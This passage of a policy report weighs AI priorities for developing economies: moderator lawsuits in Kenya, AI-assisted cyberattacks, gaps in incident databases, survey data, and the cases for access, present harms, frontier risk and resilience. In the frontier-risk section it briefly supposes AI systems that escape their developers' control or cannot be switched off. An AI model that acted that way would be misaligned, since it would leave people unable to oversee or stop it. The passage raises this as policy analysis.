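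Much of the litigation has been about whether Kenyan courts could hear the complaints. In June 2022 Meta's lawyers asked the court to dismiss Motaung's case because the company is not registered in Kenya, according to the timeline in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya*. The labour court refused in February 2023. Settlement talks with the group later failed, and a judge rejected a claim that Meta was in contempt of court. Meta lost its appeals in both cases in September 2024. In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in their case against Meta and Sama, allAfrica reports.

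These delays are worse for people who depend on the job for more than pay. Some of the moderators had come from other African countries. *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*, another of the Centre's timelines, includes a report that these moderators would have to leave Kenya if they lost their jobs. Leaving could make it much harder for them to pursue their case.

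Kenya already had labour laws and a court to apply them, but it lacked a clear rule making foreign companies responsible for conditions at their contractors. Such a rule could drive away jobs that many Kenyans want, since a company can avoid it by sending the work to another country. But counselling and a limit on hours with violent material should cost little compared with what AI developers spend on chips. A company that accepted the same conditions in its contracts everywhere would have less reason to move the work.

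A labour ministry cannot work out from the lawsuits how many data workers suffer lasting psychological harm. Workers who sue differ from those who don't, and moderators' experience may not match that of people who label street scenes for driverless cars. A survey of data workers at several contractors, with workers in other outsourced jobs for comparison, would provide much better evidence.

### Cyberattacks from abroad

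AI can harm a country that has not adopted it. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers take software that security professionals use to test a client's defences, and run it on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. AI lets them attack faster, more persistently and at lower cost, though the centre said they were exploiting no new weaknesses.

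*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned of similar campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government bodies and law enforcement. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, while the software automates the steps from scouting a network to stealing data. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), so its warning is better evidence of how the attacks work than of how many there are.

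Both agencies were particularly concerned about ARTEX, a free testing tool that attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the tool left GitHub. Some of the panels belong to researchers. Removing the tool evidently did not stop its spread, because people had already made copies. People can also keep using copies of an open model after it is withdrawn, which is why open models appeal to ministries that worry about losing access to a foreign supplier.

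Estimates of how exposed developing economies are to these campaigns rest mostly on inference. If attackers use familiar weaknesses, the most vulnerable organisations are those that install updates late and have nobody watching the network at night. Many public bodies in poorer countries fit that description, as do many in rich ones. In June 2024, before AI agents were capable of much, a ransomware attack on Indonesia's national data centre disrupted services at more than 200 public agencies, including immigration checks at airports. Officials admitted that most of the data at the affected site had no backup. An attacker with AI agents could look for many such sites at once.

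The FBI recommends automatic containment and human approval of payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Payment approval costs very little, since a finance office can require a phone call before it sends money to a new account. Automatic containment, which cuts off a suspicious machine before a person has looked at it, requires monitoring software and someone who can reconnect a clinic's computer after a false alarm. For a ministry with two technicians, tested backups and prompt updates should probably come first.

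A country's own AI law offers little protection against an attacker who is abroad and ignores it. Developers can close accounts that supply the illegal resellers, but few of those developers are based in developing economies. Governments there so have a practical interest in how foreign companies guard their models, even if they see the more speculative frontier risks as a concern for rich countries.

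### Why incident databases miss so much

Most international counts of AI harms come from databases built on news reports. The AI Incident Database collects articles that people submit and groups those about the same event into one incident. The OECD's monitor relies more on automation, and the summary in OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026) is AI-generated. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a news feed that can detect event types and processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day.

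An entry in an AI incident database can describe a single fake video or a system that affects millions of people, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many people AI has hurt. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents, because it depends on public media reports, and that no agreed standard defines a "serious" incident.

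The undercount is probably worst where people publish little in English. The AI Incident Database's *Multilingual incident reporting* explains that every report in the database was in English until its editors began to accept reports in other languages and translate them by machine. This helps only if a journalist has written about an incident and somebody submits the article. Telangana's pilot began in 2016, but the investigation that brought it to international attention appeared in English in 2024.

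Suppose a harm enters a database only if the victim realises that AI was involved, tells someone, interests a journalist, gets coverage in a language the database includes, and has that coverage noticed by an editor or a program. The database would record about a third of harms if each step had an 80% chance (0.8⁵), and about 3% if each had a 50% chance. Two countries with the same number of harms would then differ about tenfold in the record, and the country with the weaker press would look safer.

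Journalists' choices also affect which harms people hear about. *AI Incident Database's AI incident journalism analysis* points to political bias, conflicts of interest and what readers want to read as influences on those choices. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in six countries, but only two of them, India and South Africa, are developing economies, and the sample includes only articles in English. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of coverage, so the share for a theme such as privacy can fall when cyberattacks get more coverage, even if privacy violations are increasing.

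More reporting from the countries concerned would help, and *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) argues for it in Africa. Governments could also use records that never reach a newspaper, such as complaints to ration shops, clinics, banks and labour inspectors. The national incident database that India's guidelines propose would be more useful if it included these.

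A government can directly measure errors in its own systems. Telangana could have picked 400 cancelled cards at random and sent someone to each family. If 30 cancellations had been wrong, the state would have known that the true error rate was probably between 5% and 10%. It could not learn this from 205,734 applications by people who chose to apply. To find out whether Samagra Vedika was better or worse than the officials it was meant to discipline, the state would have needed a second sample from districts where officials still decided without it. That comparison is easy to arrange during a pilot but nearly impossible once every district uses the system.

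## What the public, experts and governments say should come first

Court files and incident reports can show a government what has gone wrong, but not what its citizens would give up to prevent it. Governments can ask citizens directly through surveys, but most surveys cover one topic at a time, so respondents, like governments at summits, can favour more access, more safety and more rules all at once.

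### Trust and worry in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is based on an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, partly funded the study. The researchers grouped countries into emerging and advanced economies using the International Monetary Fund's classification.

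| Share of respondents who | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| use AI at least every few months | 80% | 58% |
| are willing to trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| have experienced or seen benefits from AI | 82% | 65% |
| feel at least moderately worried about AI | 56% | 64% |
| are concerned about specific risks of AI | 78% | 79% |
| have experienced or seen job losses due to AI | 46% | 34% |
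| think current rules and safeguards are adequate | 55% | 37% |
| think there is too much AI regulation | 38% | 20% |

The "emerging" column does not match the World Bank's definition of developing economies, because at least six of its 17 countries, including Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are high-income. None was low-income at the time. But India, Nigeria, Egypt and China reported some of the highest trust of all the countries, so the Gulf states alone do not explain the difference between the columns.

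These results give limited support to the argument, often made by governments, that safeguards increase adoption by building trust. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Distrust evidently does little to keep people from using a free chatbot. It may matter more when a hospital or bank asks for their records. Four in five respondents also said they would trust a system more if it came with assurances such as human oversight or independent checks.

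### Why people who trust AI also want rules

Most people in every country except India (48%) agreed that AI regulation is necessary. Nigerians were the most willing to trust AI (79%), and most of them wanted regulation too.

Trust in AI in emerging economies seems to come more from its benefits than from a belief that it is harmless. People there were just as concerned about specific risks as people in richer countries, and more of them had seen job losses, but they were much more likely to have seen AI help someone. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI fills gaps, for instance where few people can see a doctor. The United Nations Development Programme found similar optimism in a 21-country survey for its 2025 *Human Development Report*. In countries with low or medium human development, 70% of respondents expected AI to make them more productive, and two-thirds expected to use it for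 education, health or work within a year.

Many people also seem to assume that someone already oversees AI. In India 73% of respondents thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate, and in Nigeria 70% did. Yet 83% of respondents across the survey knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, and even in China, where awareness was highest, only 49% knew of one. People who thought the safeguards were adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect). They can trust AI and still want it regulated, just as airline passengers can trust a plane and want it inspected. But if their trust depends on safeguards they only assume exist, it could disappear quickly after a scandal.

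Public confidence in AI has already fallen in some countries. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Brazilians worried about AI rose from 49% to 75%, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. In India, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 72% to 55%.

The survey method may explain part of the puzzle. Most Egyptians agreed both that AI regulation is necessary and that there is already too much of it. Someone who wants fewer but better rules could hold both views. But some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and if that tendency is more common in some countries, it would inflate both approval of AI and demand for rules in those countries' results. Where criticising the government is risky, some respondents will also have been careful when asked whether the law was adequate.

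### Who answers the questions

Gillespie and colleagues ran their survey online, so it did not reach people who are offline. They matched their samples to official statistics on age, gender and region, though not fully in every country. They did not match them on education, and half of all respondents had been to university. The contrast between emerging and advanced economies held after they adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment still compares only people who are online.

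Their figures for AI use show how much this could matter. In their survey, 83% of South African respondents reported using AI at least every few months, more than three times the share Microsoft estimated for early 2026. Microsoft's estimate may miss some users, but it is unlikely to miss enough people to explain the gap.

If half of a country's adults are online and 80% of those online trust AI, the share of all adults who trust it could be anywhere from 40%, if nobody offline does, to 90%, if everybody offline does. Weighting the online answers cannot narrow that range, because none of them come from offline adults.

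A survey that included people who are offline found much lower public awareness of AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, and in poorer ones, such as India and Kenya, Pew sends interviewers to people's homes. The sample outside the United States was 28,333 adults, interviewed between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, and that awareness was generally higher in richer countries. In the online survey a few months earlier, 92% of Indian respondents said they used AI regularly or semi-regularly.

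A ministry that based its AI policy on the online results would mainly be hearing from people who already have internet access. They may well care more about faster services, and less about electricity or ration cards, than the people the survey missed.

### What the wording allows people to say

Pew Research Center asked whether people were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 16% were more excited, 34% more concerned and 42% equally both. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports a 30-country online survey that asked about excitement and nervousness separately. On average, 52% said AI products and services excited them and 53% said these made them nervous. A newspaper could accurately report either 16% or 52% as the share of people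 excited about AI that year, depending on which survey it cited.

Offering a middle option has a similar effect. Gillespie and colleagues let people answer that benefits and risks were balanced, and 26% did. Only eight of the 47 countries had a majority who thought the benefits were greater. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on both surveys, concludes that majorities in most countries think the benefits are greater.

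In the Melbourne survey, researchers randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in health care or AI in hiring and promotion. Of those asked about health care, 52% were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% of those asked about hiring and promotion. A government that asked its citizens only about AI in general would miss this difference.

Three-quarters of the Melbourne respondents wanted international laws on AI, and majorities also wanted national regulation, joint regulation with industry, self-regulation by industry and an independent regulator. Support for international laws was at least 60% in every country surveyed, though the American government rejects global governance. Yet many people distrust the United States and China, whose agreement such laws would need most. Axios reports that in Pew's survey, 48% had little or no trust in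 the United States to regulate AI and 60% had little or none in China, while 55% had at least some trust in their own country. Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* notes that trust in national regulation was high in India, Indonesia and Israel. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76% of people in Indonesia and a global average of 54%.

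None of these questions makes people choose between priorities. In the Melbourne survey, 85% were concerned about cybersecurity, 80% about job loss, 76% about unequal access and 68% about bias. These percentages rank worries, and people can worry most about something they don't expect a government to fix. A better question would have people divide 100 shillings of public money among internet access, AI tools for clinics, safety tests and an office that handles complaints. Interviewers would have to ask it in person, in local languages, and explain each item to people who have barely heard of AI.

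### What African governments and experts put first

The African Union's foreign ministers endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy is meant to guide the union's 55 members but does not bind them. Its five aims are to capture AI's benefits, build the ability to develop and use it, minimise risks, attract investment, and cooperate within Africa and beyond. It emphasises agriculture, health, education and adaptation to climate change. The risks it discusses include bias, job losses, disinformation and damage to indigenous knowledge, so its idea of safety is much wider than the one governments adopted at Bletchley.

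The strategy's purpose is development, but its timetable puts governance early. In the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, governments are supposed to write national strategies, set up institutions to oversee AI, train people and find money. The larger projects come later. This order makes sense if a country needs competent officials before it can buy AI well, though it also delays the most expensive work. Developing countries have asked for help with capacity at the United Nations, which fits the strategy's emphasis.

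A text that 55 governments can accept will mention nearly every priority, so it is weak evidence of which ones any single government would give up, and national budgets would be better evidence.

Experts give more weight to risk, but the results depend on how pollsters find them. In August 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI polled about 350 experts from 68 countries, mostly people it reached through UN networks. About seven in ten were concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Roughly three-quarters were concerned about damage to reliable information, and a similar share about wealth and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. These concerns overlap more with the African Union's than with those raised at the Bletchley summit. But people in UN networks probably care more about international inequality than most engineers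 do, and the advisory body did not ask them to trade one aim for another.

In a larger exercise, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in the United States asked experts what people must do "right now to reinforce human and systems resilience". In *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), the vast majority of respondents wanted a coordinated effort, led by institutions rather than left to individuals, to help people and institutions withstand the effects of AI. The wording of the question makes this result less striking, because experts who thought cheap access mattered more had no natural place to say so. One contributor's essay did stress that the transformation would be "profoundly unequal", within societies as much as between them (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

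Expert opinion also cannot substitute for public opinion. The *AI Index Report* finds wide gaps between what the two groups expect AI to do to jobs, the economy and health care. Good surveys of specialists who live and work in developing economies would help, since a clinician in Kano and an AI researcher in London have different expertise.

### Access first

People who argue about AI priorities often present their own view as the only sensible one, a habit that *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) criticised. Each of the main views has a better case than its opponents usually acknowledge.

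Abhishek Singh made wider access to AI a central goal of the New Delhi summit, and Indermit Gill of the World Bank thinks poor countries can benefit from AI without building large models. On this view, delaying adoption also harms people, and the harm may grow over time, because firms and officials learn by using AI, and a country with few users will have few people who understand it well enough to regulate it.

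Critics reply that AI can leave poor people worse off, as it did with Kenya's weaker firms and Telangana's ration cards. Supporters of access can answer that an imperfect tutor is better than none, and that a government can start with cheap tools for narrow tasks. That answer is strong where AI provides a new service, but it fails where AI decides who gets an existing one, because people can lose a benefit they already have, such as a ration card.

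### Present harms first

In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote a reply with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from choices that companies and other organisations make. In their view, talk of a future superintelligence distracts from the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power.

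This view suits a government with few specialists. Such a government can investigate a past harm, identify someone responsible and check whether a remedy worked. The workers, widows and pensioners affected also have less political influence than the companies that want to sell AI.

A policy built on past cases may prepare a country only for older technology. The system in Telangana matched records in databases and had little in common with a current AI agent. Gebru and her co-authors could answer that a right to notice, reasons and an appeal works whatever software made the decision, so officials who learn to enforce it now will be ready for later systems. That is true of decisions by a ministry or a bank, but the right would not help a hospital attacked by a stranger abroad, who would not comply with it.

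### Frontier risk first

Yoshua Bengio is not allowed to recommend policies in the *International AI Safety Report*, but he has done so elsewhere. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that companies are racing to build systems that could act on their own, and that people could permanently lose control of them. They wanted large developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable future systems or halt their development.

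For a developing economy, the most important part of the argument is that a country can refuse to buy a faulty credit model but cannot keep out an engineered disease or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. If such an event is irreversible, there will be no recorded cases to learn from beforehand. Poorer countries might also suffer more because they have fewer hospitals and smaller reserves.

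The usual objection to prioritizing frontier risk is that nobody has measured its probability, while malaria and illiteracy are certain. Another is that a ministry in Lilongwe has no influence over a laboratory in San Francisco, so an official there may achieve nothing by working on frontier risk but will probably achieve something by working on clinics. Kratsios adds that talk of speculative risks keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

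Bengio and his co-authors can easily answer Kratsios, because they aimed their demands at a handful of rich developers and not at a start-up in Nairobi. The point about influence is harder. A safer frontier model benefits the whole world, so each small country gains by leaving the work to others. Acting together changes this somewhat. The African Union could ask for incident reports and test results on behalf of 55 countries, and it would need only a few specialists to read them, which is a modest use of staff even to someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely.

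### Resilience as an alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the choice between slowing AI down and rushing it out. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. People in one quadrant expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who expect AI to be just as powerful but want to slow it down. People in the opposite quadrant treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

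They count themselves among those who take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where an enthusiast expects AI to cure nearly every disease soon and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. They accept the sceptic's point but think it should start a discussion about how to make trials faster without making them less safe. Policymakers in a developing economy could ask the same about its own bottlenecks. If a clinic's AI tool fails whenever the power does, the electricity supply may need funding before the software.

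Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad set of defences against AI's risks. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would be one of them, but resilience, which they call the most neglected, would become central. They reason that capable models will remain widely available, so a defence that depends on every developer behaving well will sometimes fail. They have an interest in calling resilience neglected, because they announced a new research organisation, STABL, in the same essay. They may still be right, and Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* likewise finds plenty of detailed discussion of how to build and align AI but little of how to prepare society for it.

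Resilience appeals to a government that cannot influence developers, because most of the work can be done domestically. Many of the measures also help with problems unrelated to AI. Tested backups are useful after a flood or an ordinary crime as well as an AI-driven attack, and a way to appeal decisions protects people from corrupt clerks as well as bad algorithms. To decide where to begin, a ministry could use a method such as the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which is designed to assess how vulnerable a country is to the risks of advanced AI and how well it could cope. The framework starts from the observation that tests of a model alone are a poor predictor of the model's effects in a particular society.

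For resilience, Kapoor and colleagues count on institutions to keep society stable, but they also say these institutions need serious reform. In a country where the data protection board has four members, or the ration office cannot explain its own decisions, reform may be slower than the spread of AI. Someone who holds Bengio's position would add that backups are no use against a system that nobody can switch off. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since they want alignment as well as resilience. But a poor country that spends its money on resilience still depends on richer ones for alignment.
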